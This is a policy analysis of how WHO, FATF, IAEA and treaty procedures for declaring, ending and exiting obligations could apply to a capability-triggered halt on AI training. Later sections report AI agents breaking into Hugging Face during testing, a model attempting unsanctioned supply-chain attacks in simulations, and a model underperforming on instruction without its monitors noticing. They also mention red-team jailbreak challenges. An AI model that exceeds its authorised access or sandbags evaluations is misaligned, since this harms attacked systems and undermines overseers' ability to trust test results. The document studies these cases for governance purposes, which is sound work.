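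Countries that leave international organisations seem to suffer for it. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) finds that after a country leaves, political risk raters are more likely to downgrade it, other states sign fewer treaties with it, and it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the Security Council. Some of these countries may have been becoming less reliable anyway. The organisations usually survive, although von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that losing founding members can hasten an organisation's end.

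### Why nobody can resign from the grey list

None of the three countries on the FATF's black list is an FATF member. A country could leave its regional body, but that would itself be a ground for review. Leaving also wouldn't change how banks treat the country, because they check the list rather than membership.

Leaving would also make an FATF listing harder to end, because a government that refused to admit assessors could not get the site visit it needs for removal. Refusing to cooperate with the IAEA, by contrast, weakens the Agency's evidence, because inspectors lose access. The FATF can tolerate uncooperative countries because banks see a country that hides its records as riskier.

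### Making exit slower or more expensive

Anyone proposing to restrict withdrawal has to address the argument that easy exit brings more states in. Helfer compares an exit clause to insurance. Governments cannot foresee how a treaty will turn out, so more of them will join and accept stricter duties if they know they can leave. They may also leave openly instead of staying and cheating. The NPT began with a term of 25 years, and its parties extended it indefinitely only in 1995.

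The opposing argument is that states invest little in a treaty that others may soon abandon. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, an economic working paper, develops a model in which the possibility of exit lowers how much states should cooperate at the start. Neither side has directly measured how exit clauses affect whether states join. Most treaties have exit clauses, which shows that governments like them, but not how many governments would have stayed out without one.

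**Longer notice.** *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) has the best data, from a random sample of 142 agreements. About 60% had an exit clause, although fewer than half of the security agreements did. Notice periods of six or 12 months are the most common. Finke calculates that four months would be at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements whose notice periods Koremenos and Nau analysed, so the NPT's three months is short. Most of the sampled agreements are between two states, so the sample is an imperfect guide to treaties with nearly 200 parties.

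Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, cites a later finding by Koremenos that notice periods tend to be longer where states are tempted to cheat. A longer period gives negotiators more time and keeps the state bound while they talk. It works on governments that care about appearing lawful, such as Canada, which waited the full year required to leave the Kyoto Protocol. It would have done little in 2003, when North Korea ignored even the three months required by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Security treaties would probably lose the most members by requiring long notice, because a government that fears a sudden threat will not want to wait a year before it can respond. For a treaty with a target like Kyoto's, the notice period should last at least until someone has counted the results.

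**Liability for earlier breaches.** The Vienna Convention already holds a state that leaves a treaty responsible for breaches it committed before its exit took effect. After Trinidad and Tobago left the American Convention on Human Rights, for example, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights kept its power to hear complaints about earlier conduct. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed the same principle for the NPT. The rule should deter few states from joining, since a government that intends to comply gives up nothing. But someone still has to pursue the state after it leaves, and the rule does not cover a state that leaves before its breach is complete.

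**Return of supplied equipment.** The 2009 resolution also encouraged countries that export nuclear goods to reserve the right to demand them back if the buyer leaves its safeguards agreement or the Board finds it in non-compliance. Suppliers can write this condition into their contracts without changing the NPT. It could make the treaty's promise of peaceful technology less attractive to buyers who think the Board might make a politically motivated finding. The condition also does not cover the most dangerous equipment. North Korea built its plutonium reactor itself, and Iran based its first centrifuges on designs and parts from a Pakistani smuggling network. Even when the sale was lawful, a reactor that has been running for years is hard to ship back.

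**Automatic review.** In the same resolution, the Security Council promised to address any notice of withdrawal from the NPT "without delay". A review places little burden on a law-abiding state, so it should do little to discourage states from joining. Its value depends on what the reviewers can do, and a permanent member can still veto any penalty. A stronger version would require the departing state to admit inspectors during the notice period for a final check of its material. A refusal would then be a separate breach, committed while the state was still a party.

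Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas advise the remaining members to treat a notice of withdrawal as a chance to negotiate, because the state may not have firmly decided to leave. North Korea's decision to suspend its notice in 1993 supports this advice. But concessions can reward the threat to leave. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and then stayed. If members make concessions whenever a state gives notice after an adverse finding, other states facing a finding will learn to give notice too.

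## Ending a declaration

A government that can see how a declaration will end has less reason to leave the treaty or stop cooperating. The FATF gives each country it grey-lists a set of tasks and removes the country once it has completed them. The WHO and the IAEA are much vaguer about how a declaration ends. Polio has been an international emergency for more than 12 years. The IAEA's Board of Governors closed its file on Iran's past weapons work in 2015, and within four years inspectors had found uranium particles at a site Iran had never declared.

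### Expiry and renewal at the WHO

A PHEIC has no expiry date, but under WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), the temporary recommendations issued with it lapse after three months. The Director-General can extend them for up to three months at a time or withdraw them early. To end the emergency itself, the Director-General consults the affected state, hears the Emergency Committee's views and then decides. An affected state can also propose ending the emergency and argue for this before the committee. The regulations contain no separate test for ending an emergency, so in principle it ends when the event no longer meets the definition of a PHEIC.

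Renewal lets the WHO revise its advice. When it reviewed its Covid-19 recommendations on 30 April 2020, the virus was spreading within many countries, and the WHO added advice for places that could not test most suspected cases (WHO, 2020).

The regulations also bar temporary recommendations from continuing beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the emergency was determined, which for polio meant May 2015. The WHO seems to treat each renewal as a new determination, which would mean the limit never takes effect. For example, WHO's *statement of 41rst meeting of polio ihr* (2025) records that the Director-General "determined" on 9 April 2025 that polio was still an emergency and extended the recommendations from that day.

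In 2026, WHO seems to have missed even the three-month deadline for renewing its polio recommendations. The polio committee met on 14 January and WHO released its statement on 4 March, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *30 Countries At-Risk For Poliovirus Transmission* (2026), so any extension announced then should have run out by early June. The committee met again on 14 May, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), but Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat* (2026) dates the next extension from 21 August. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status* (2026) dates it from May, but in that case it ran out in August, before the committee's next meeting on 30 September. With either start date, the recommendations apparently lapsed for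 several weeks.

| Emergency | Declared | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | Still in force in November 2026 | Over 12 years |
| Covid-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 | 3 years 3 months |
| Mpox, 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 | Under 10 months |
| Mpox, 2024 | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | Almost 13 months |

### Polio after twelve years

After 12 years, the polio emergency cannot be much of an alarm, and its remaining value is mostly administrative. It gives the WHO a basis for sorting countries by risk and for advising infected countries to vaccinate people before they travel abroad. TravelHealthPro's *Polio* (2026) lists 21 countries and territories whose status changed after the September meeting. A country stays under watch for another 12 months after the committee judges it free of the virus.

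It is hard to say how much the recommendations achieve. Nannini and Burci (2024) point out in *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)* that the regulations provide no way to monitor whether states follow the recommendations.

The best argument for keeping the polio emergency in place is that low case numbers can be misleading. The WHO had counted only four cases of wild polio in 2026 when it announced the August extension, three in Afghanistan and one in Pakistan. But 57 environmental samples in Pakistan had tested positive, and vaccinators could not reach about 250,000 children in the south of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province. The committee unanimously favoured renewal and warned against treating the fall in cases as proof that the vaccination programme was good enough. Its caution is reasonable, since wild polio cases fell to six worldwide in 2021 and then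 rose to 99 in 2024.

A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) has to be an "extraordinary event". In the statement that ended the Covid-19 emergency, WHO (2023) called the disease "an established and ongoing health issue", a description that fits polio at least as well. A week later, WHO's *Statement of the thirty-fifth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* recorded a unanimous decision to extend the polio emergency. Unlike Covid-19, polio could be eradicated. That is a good reason to keep vaccinating, but the definition of a PHEIC does not mention eradication.

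The WHO could give the same advice through standing recommendations, which do not require an emergency. The polio committee acknowledged concerns about the emergency's "lengthy duration" in December 2023 and suggested exploring this option. Standing recommendations must go to the World Health Assembly for consideration, so the change would give member states more say over measures that have lasted for years. If the WHO hesitates, it is probably because donors could take the end of the emergency to mean that polio is no longer a problem.

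### Covid-19 and mpox

The Covid-19 committee advised ending the emergency because deaths, hospital admissions and intensive-care admissions were falling and most people had some immunity. It accepted that the virus could still evolve unpredictably. Tedros ended the emergency on 5 May 2023 because long-term management had become more suitable than emergency measures. He said the disease was still causing harm and had killed someone every three minutes in the previous week.

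WHO ended its Covid-19 emergency measures gradually. In its *Statement on the fifteenth meeting of the International Health Regulations 2005 Emergency* (2023), it told states to keep following the temporary recommendations while a review committee drafted standing ones. WHO issued its first standing recommendations, for Covid-19 and mpox, in August 2023. Those for mpox were due to expire on 20 August 2024 and those for Covid-19 on 30 April 2025.

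Tedros declared a second mpox emergency six days before the WHO's mpox recommendations were due to expire, and the WHO then extended them for a year. The second declaration is weak evidence that ending the first emergency in May 2023 was premature, because the first concerned a different branch of the virus, and those cases had fallen sharply. The second mainly concerned the DRC and its neighbours.

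Ending the emergency had a downside, because an active committee would have met every few months and could have examined the rising numbers from the DRC. The WHO did not declare a new emergency until 265 days after its notice about the disease's expansion there. Still, an open emergency might not have brought the DRC vaccines any sooner, since renewals usually attract little attention.

### How a country leaves the grey list

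The FATF removes a country from its list in two steps. Its members first judge from the country's reports that it has substantially completed its action plan. Assessors then visit to check that the reforms are working and that the country can sustain them. If the visit goes well, the plenary removes the country.

Côte d'Ivoire joined the list on 25 October 2024, according to allAfrica (2026). Its plan covered financial supervision, investigations, information sharing and enforcement. The FATF judged the plan substantially complete on 19 June 2026 and removed the country on 30 October, after a visit. The final check took a little over four months, the interval between two plenaries. A country that just misses the standard in June has to wait until at least October for another decision.

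Bulgaria, Monaco and the DRC left the list on the same day. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that all four will keep working with their regional bodies. At the same meeting, the FATF criticised Vietnam's slow progress and said it would consider further steps if the country did not improve by the next plenary. A listing does not expire on its own.

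The visit can show that reforms exist but not that they will last. Iraq left the list in 2018, presumably after a similar check, and was back on it in June 2026. Evaluations are many years apart, so a government can let its controls weaken for a long time before the FATF thoroughly examines them again. Still, eight years is a fairly long time to stay off the list. Iraq's return may also reflect tougher standards, in which case the original removal was not a mistake.

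### Closing a file at the IAEA

The IAEA has no fixed procedure for ending a non-compliance case. In practice, the Secretariat reports that it has resolved its questions, and the Board stops treating the country as a special case.

Libya's case was fairly straightforward. Before the Board made its finding in March 2004, Libya had handed over its weapons-related equipment and documents and agreed to act as if the Additional Protocol were in force. In September 2008 the Secretariat reported that the questions about Libya's past programme were no longer outstanding and that inspections would become routine. Those inspections were still useful in 2023, when inspectors found that about 2.5 tonnes of natural uranium was missing from a Libyan site. Local forces soon said they had found it nearby.

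Iran's case was much harder because Iran denied having had a weapons programme. In July 2015 it agreed with the IAEA on a "road map", a schedule for answering questions about its past work. In its final assessment that December, the IAEA's Secretariat concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to developing a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003 and had continued some activities until 2009. It found no sign that the work had gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some technical skills.

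On 15 December the Board noted that Iran had carried out the steps in the road map on schedule and closed the matter. It did not require Iran to admit anything or the Secretariat to confirm that every answer was true. Closing the matter helped the nuclear deal take effect the next month.

Israel took a large archive of Iranian nuclear documents from Tehran in 2018, and inspectors found uranium particles in 2019. Iran argued that the Board had already settled questions about the past. The Secretariat had the better argument, because the Board had closed an inquiry into weapons work but had not released Iran from its duty to declare all its nuclear material. Even so, Iran's objection would have been harder to sustain if the Board's resolution had specified what kind of evidence would reopen the inquiry.

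The Board closed the old inquiry because Iran had completed a list of steps, which was easier to verify than whether Iran had told the truth. The decision is still defensible, because the deal brought strict limits and much more inspection, and Iran was unlikely to have accepted it with the inquiry open.

### Finke's conditions for easing limits on AI

Finke considers how governments could end an agreement that caps the computing power developers may use to train an AI model. He calls a condition for raising the cap a "relaxation condition". A "termination condition" is a relaxation condition that ends the agreement for good. None of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed ends when the parties meet a specified definition of success. Their provisions on ending mostly cover what happens when a state wants to leave early.

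He judges possible conditions by four tests:

- accuracy: whether the condition captures the real level of risk, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it
- verifiability: whether everyone can tell when the condition has been met
- sovereignty: whether governments keep enough freedom to change course
- precedent: whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements

He ranks accuracy highest, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. His ratings are qualitative.

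| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
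| Conditions specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers safety research and society's ability to cope with powerful AI. One possible condition is that paid testers fail to make a model produce harmful answers. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded on all ten questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

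The precedents support Finke's view that accuracy and verifiability tend to conflict. The Board could easily verify that Iran had followed the road map, but this was a poor predictor of whether questions would return. The FATF does better because assessors check reforms in the country, although Iraq shows that even a successful check goes out of date. Finke doubts that an absence of incidents under the cap would show that training above it was safe, and the polio committee distrusts low case counts for a similar reason. Finke's "medium" rating for the accuracy of the no-incidents condition therefore seems too high.

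Finke recommends that the agreement last five years. During that time the parties would set up an organization to propose conditions for relaxing the agreement. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events.

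He borrows the idea of settling details later from the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed states to research on the ozone layer before the Montreal Protocol set limits. His limits, however, would apply from the start, and only the conditions for easing them would be settled later. The FATF, by contrast, agrees on the conditions with a country before listing it. That is easier because the work of a bank regulator is roughly understood, whereas nobody knows what would make a much more capable AI model safe. Waiting for better knowledge is sensible, but governments would have to accept a halt before they know what would end it.

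Requiring the parties to approve the conditions would protect them from an organization that kept adding demands, as the FATF did when it gave Pakistan a second action plan. But it would also give a party that wants to resume training a reason to reject every proposal.

### Lapse unless renewed, or stand until lifted

The default matters most when decisions are difficult. The WHO's recommendations lapse unless renewed, but a single official can renew them on expert advice, so the polio measures have lasted 12 years. A grey listing stands until the FATF's members lift it by consensus, so a few governments can keep a country on the list. The snapback clause worked because sanctions relief ended unless the Security Council voted to continue it.

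Suppose 30 governments join a halt and decide by a two-thirds majority, so any 11 can block a decision by withholding their votes. Those 11 can end the halt if it lapses without a vote to renew it, or keep it in place if it lasts until a vote to lift it.

More frequent renewal votes raise the risk that a halt will end by accident. If a halt had a 95% chance of surviving each vote, it would have about an 81% chance of lasting five years with annual votes, but only about a 38% chance with votes every three months. The 95% is invented, and the calculation assumes that the votes are independent.

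A halt that expires unless renewed favours those who lose from it, above all the countries with the leading developers. Finke warns that companies confident that the halt will expire would use the remaining time to prepare larger training runs, and that the renewal date would attract lobbying. Supporters of renewal would also have to show that the danger persists, even though halted training would produce little new evidence of it.

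A halt that stands until lifted favours the governments most afraid of AI. It also favours countries that are behind, because their developers can catch up to the cap while the leaders wait. Opponents of the halt would have to show that training had become safe. They might never manage it, and the halt could then outlast its purpose, as the polio emergency arguably has.

Under Finke's plan, the halt ends if the parties agree on neither the conditions nor an extension, however dangerous training still is. The plan is supposed to put accuracy first, yet its fallback is a fixed time limit, which he rates low on accuracy. His withdrawal clause already offers a way out to governments that might not sign without an end date. It lets a state leave at four months' notice if circumstances change drastically, and the halt can continue for the others. The expiry rule, by contrast, could let one government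 end the halt for everyone by refusing to agree. Finke suggests letting a chosen subset of the parties approve the conditions, which would reduce this problem if the same subset could also extend the halt.

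## Applying the procedures to an AI capability trigger

Someone must declare an AI halt before it can expire. For now, it is mainly developers who formally declare that their own frontier models have crossed a dangerous threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. It confirmed the finding on 1 September and released the model two days later.

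### OpenAI's verdict on its own model

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, a set of capability thresholds and planned responses, in December 2023. Under the framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

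According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached its first conclusion on the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, and published it the next day. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical level 25 days later.

OpenAI's own experts did much of the testing. They had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without giving it ideas. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, but Astra defeated the official release in another 12 hours. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

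Irregular, an outside security firm, also tested Astra. The model solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This may not conflict with OpenAI's result, since the two teams may have attacked different targets. OpenAI withheld the names of its targets because some systems could still be vulnerable. That is a good reason, but without the names, outsiders can't judge whether the targets were as well protected as the criterion requires.

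OpenAI's finding is fairly believable because it led the company to delay and restrict its own product, although a reputation for building the most powerful model also has commercial value. A developer that wanted to deny crossing a threshold would control the evidence just as OpenAI did.

Under the framework, the finding required OpenAI to have stronger safeguards but not to stop training. OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were good enough for release after hearing from an internal Safety Advisory Group. The WHO Director-General also decides after hearing from the Emergency Committee, but does not govern the country with the outbreak.

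OpenAI did pause some training for two weeks, but after a separate incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August, four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical. OpenAI had tied the restart to better security, so restarting before the confirmation was reasonable on its own terms. Under a halt trigger, however, the confirmation would have started a new pause or extended the existing one.

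Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 28 September that Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches a target by tampering with software or services the target relies on. OpenAI had described Astra as better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. Simulations do not show how the released product behaves with all its safeguards, so the finding does not prove OpenAI wrong. The finding came 25 days after Astra's release, too late to affect it.

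### The US–China channel and the White House accord

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal left out chip export controls. Five days later, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to set up a channel.

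The agreement commits the United States and China to communicate about incidents but apparently not to a common definition of an incident. On 17 November, with talks due in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the communication channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent still listed a direct channel among the aims of the talks, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

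In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. The International Health Regulations (IHR) handle the same problem with a 24-hour deadline and four questions about the outbreak.

The specialists also suggested different thresholds. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face could meet Triolo's threshold if it crossed a border, but might not meet Chan's. Neither threshold would cover Astra's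 test results, because a model can cross a capability threshold in a laboratory before anything goes wrong outside it. A channel limited to incidents would give no warning in that case, which is the one that matters most for a capability trigger.

The White House safety accord that six technology companies signed in September is voluntary, so it cannot make a developer stop.

### Who would declare under the draft schemes

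Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would halt dangerous training from the start, so nobody would have to declare that a model had become dangerous. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times that much computation.

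An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. While the Council had only two members, either government could block any decision unless the rules gave one of them a casting vote. The Council could later admit other powerful states, but Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changes, to allow quick responses.

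The parties could change the compute limits after the agreement took effect, and they would probably have to as algorithms improve. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 5 × 10²³ after one year to hold capability constant. An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol takes at least 14 months, by which time efficiency would have risen about 2.2 times. The draft also restricts research on algorithms, which should slow these gains, but inspectors would find research much harder to detect than a large training run.

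*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), argues that such an agreement is unlikely until a crisis makes inaction too damaging. It calls on governments to prepare treaty texts now, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks. AI safety institutes would receive formal mandates to respond to a crisis, and each government would define in advance the conditions that activate its emergency powers.

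Their examples, such as the international nuclear safety norms that the Chernobyl disaster led to, support the claim that crises can produce rules. But they concede that crises have not reliably produced good governance, and cite the disjointed response to Covid-19 as a warning. A trigger that required a visible crisis would also share the main weakness of the famine thresholds, which are met only after harm has happened. Red lines could avoid this if they covered test results as well as damage.

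Belfield would make access to advanced chips depend on compliance. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and a country without certification could not import the chips.

| Provision | Closest precedent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "cannot rule out" finding | The IAEA Board's power to act when inspectors cannot verify that there was no diversion | The company judges itself |
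| US–China incident channel | Notification under the IHR | No published threshold or deadline |
| Executive Council (Scher and colleagues) | Permanent members of the UN Security Council | Two governments at first instead of five |
| Changes to compute limits (Scher and colleagues) | Montreal Protocol adjustment | A few governments decide for all |
| Red lines (Wilkinson and colleagues) | Written criteria for health emergencies and famine | Governments have not yet agreed on the lines |
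| Crisis mandates for AI institutes (Wilkinson and colleagues) | The WHO Director-General's power to declare | National bodies would hold the power |
| Chips only for certified countries (Belfield) | Montreal Protocol ban on trade with states outside the treaty | The penalty also covers members that fail certification |

None of these proposals covers every step from a test result to a binding halt. Scher and colleagues propose limits and inspections but no capability finding. Wilkinson and colleagues leave the decision to stop mainly to national governments, which could reach different conclusions about the same model.

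### From a test result to a vote in 30 days

Suppose 30 governments, including those of the United States and China, agree that training above a set size will stop if any model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity. A director with a technical staff can order a provisional halt, which the governments must then confirm. The times below come from the precedents where possible.

| Day | Step | Basis for the timing |
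|---|---|---|
| 0 | A developer's tests suggest that its model may be Critical | – |
| 1 | The developer notifies its government and the director | 24-hour deadline under the IHR |
| 3 | Inspectors repeat the most important tests, and the director consults the host government | 48-hour limit on consultation under the IHR |
| 5 | The director orders a provisional halt in all 30 countries | The WHO declared the 2026 Ebola emergency two days after laboratory confirmation |
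| 26 | A panel of outside experts publishes its findings | OpenAI took 25 days from its first announcement to confirmation |
| 30 | The governments vote | Assumed |
| 120 | The halt expires unless they renew it | Three-month limit on WHO temporary recommendations |

The director acts on day 5 with the evidence OpenAI had on 6 August, which was enough to say that the model might be Critical but not that it was. The case for acting this early depends on how the harm from a needless halt compares with the harm from a missed alarm. Suppose a needless provisional halt of 25 days does 1 unit of harm and a missed alarm does 9. The director should then stop training if the probability that the model is Critical is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. On day 30 the governments are deciding whether to extend the halt by 90 days. A needless extension would do 3.6 units of harm at the same rate, so they should require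 a probability above 3.6/(3.6 + 9), or about 29%.

These loss figures are invented. The calculation also assumes that a missed alarm does as much harm during the first 25 days as during the following 90. If the harm would take months to develop, the case for a provisional halt is weaker. The Hugging Face break-in suggests harm can come quickly, because those agents did their damage during testing.

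On day 3 the host government might dispute the result. Under the IHR, the decision would then go to the expert committee first, which in this example could add three weeks. The AI agreement would therefore have to require the director to consult the host government but allow the director to act without its consent.

The voting rule determines what happens on day 30. Suppose the governments copy the Montreal Protocol and require two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the countries with frontier developers and a majority of the other countries. If only the United States and China have frontier developers, a majority of those countries means both of them, so either could end the halt by refusing to confirm it.

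They could instead copy the snapback clause and let the halt continue unless the same majorities vote to end it. Either country could then keep the halt going, but only until day 120. The leading country would probably prefer the first rule and its rival the second. A provisional halt followed by a vote is still useful under either rule, because an objecting government has to vote in public after the experts have published their findings.

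If the panel finds that the model cannot defeat fully hardened targets, the governments let the halt lapse. Developers everywhere lose 25 days of large-scale training, but they can resume from saved versions of their models, much as OpenAI restarted its paused run.

### Precedent delays at the speed of AI progress

The research organisation METR measures AI progress by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model can complete in half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time by AISI and Anthropic are closer to four months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives an older figure of eight months, but it refers to performance in some areas and not specifically to METR's measure.

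At one doubling every four months, the growth factor during a delay of *d* days is 2 to the power *d*/122. The table also shows the growth factors at the faster and slower rates.

| Delay | Days | Doublings at four months | Growth at four months | Growth at 89 days | Growth at eight months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola declaration, 2026 | 12 | 0.1 | 1.1× | 1.1× | 1.0× |
| Covid-19 declaration | 30 | 0.25 | 1.2× | 1.3× | 1.1× |
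| Ebola declaration, West Africa | 138 | 1.1 | 2.2× | 2.9× | 1.5× |
| Ebola declaration, Kivu | 350 | 2.9 | 7.3× | 15× | 2.7× |
| Shortest Montreal Protocol adjustment | About 426 | 3.5 | 11× | 28× | 3.4× |
| Iran, from the 2025 finding to referral | 454 | 3.7 | 13× | 34× | 3.6× |

If a model could do 16-hour tasks on the day of the Iran finding, its successor could have done tasks of about 210 hours, or more than five working weeks, by the day of the referral. Even at the slowest rate, the successor could have done tasks of about 58 hours. A declaring body as slow as the IAEA Board would be judging a model that developers had long since replaced.

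Task length is only a proxy for danger. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a model that can complete longer tasks is not necessarily better at hacking or more likely to disobey. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so nobody can be sure the trend still holds for the best models.

Specific abilities can also increase much more suddenly than the trend suggests. One of OpenAI's internal tests measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software like that used to contain AI agents. The previous model succeeded on one of 22 targets, and Astra succeeded on ten. A jump like this could happen during a one-month delay, although a month may also pass without a new model.

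The conversion also applies only while training continues. In the 30-day example, task length would grow by about 3% in the five days before the provisional halt. The experts and governments could then take three and a half weeks to decide, during which the participating developers would advance little except through better algorithms and better ways of using existing models. Imposing the provisional halt quickly therefore matters much more than voting quickly, because without the halt, any delay in voting would allow more training.

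### Evidence that only the developer has

The WHO can use press reports and foreign laboratories to learn about outbreaks, and atmospheric stations can detect a banned chemical released in another country. Outsiders usually have no comparable way to learn what an unreleased AI model can do. Wilkinson and colleagues note that private companies control most of the data on what AI can do and how it fails.

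The model may also produce misleading evidence. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on tests, the model could do so without the company's monitors detecting it. This does not show that Astra hides its abilities without being told to. But an uncooperative developer could give the same instruction before inspectors arrived, whereas a government cannot alter plutonium's properties by instruction.

Instead of relying on a developer's report, inspectors could test models themselves during training, on the developer's own computers, and compare the results with the developer's internal records. Belfield proposes independent tests throughout training and thinks they may require access to the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. This would probably work with a willing company, but it would be harder to arrange in China, which, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, cannot accept outside access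 to confidential weights and training processes.

Governments would have to build secure test sites and recruit inspectors as skilled as a leading laboratory's staff. The sites can be dangerous. AISI has published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during one of its own routine cyber tests, and on 1 October it described changes to its security. The agreement would also need a version of the IAEA's paragraph 19, so that a developer could not prevent a declaration by refusing access. "Cannot rule out" would be a workable standard for such a rule, since OpenAI has already applied it to itself.

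### Two rivals and everyone behind them

Almost every country can have a disease outbreak, but the best-known frontier AI developers are mostly in the United States and China. A government that expects to win the AI race, or to overtake its rival, has little interest in a rule that stops both sides. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States sees no reason to limit its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

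Having few companies and governments involved does help. Belfield thinks regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the largest companies, and two governments can negotiate faster than 198. Russia and China gave up their veto over one set of sanctions in 2015 because they wanted the nuclear deal, so rivals can accept such terms when they want something in return. But nobody has yet identified what either country would accept in exchange for letting someone else decide when its developers must stop.

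Even if the two agreed, other developers would catch up. In AISI's tests of hacking ability, the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in earlier tests. A 120-day halt limited to the leading companies would end at about the time their closest followers reached them. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries would probably last a couple of years before someone else did.

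The two governments would first need the domestic reporting laws that Triolo described and a shared technical staff. They would also need controls on chips that reach developers in other countries. Scher and colleagues propose banning clusters of more than 16 advanced chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. The ban would cover many universities and ordinary businesses, and inspectors would have to find chips that companies have already bought, which will be more numerous the longer governments wait.

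### The cost of a halt without a substitute

Governments can ignore the WHO's advice in a health emergency, but they would have to obey a binding AI halt, which would cost developers and investors money even if the declaration were mistaken. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would mean giving up useful technology, ending the American lead, putting commercial secrets at risk and hurting financial markets. Governments will therefore demand stronger evidence than the WHO needs to declare an emergency, and the declaring body will be tempted to wait.

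A halt would cost much less if existing models stayed in use, and less still if it were short. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while its competitors were free to continue. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the company chose what to pause and when to resume.

If a halt allows data centres to run finished models but forbids them to train new ones, inspectors must be able to tell which they are doing. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first, until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring inside the chips. Without reliable monitoring, a halt would have to shut down far more computing than it otherwise would, which would make it more costly.

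Under the Montreal Protocol, the lack of good substitutes for methyl bromide led to long exemptions. An existing AI model is an adequate substitute for the next one for many uses, but a poor one for a government or company that wants to be ahead, which values the next model for its greater capability.

The first requests for exemptions would probably be for cyber defence. OpenAI argues that models like Astra should help defenders find flaws before attackers do, and it offers vetted users fewer restrictions. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 92% of requests to build a working exploit demonstration under the reduced restrictions, compared with 2.4% without them. Defenders have a legitimate need for this ability, but it is close to the ability that made the model Critical. An exemption to train better defensive models would therefore let developers improve the capability that the halt was meant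 to contain.

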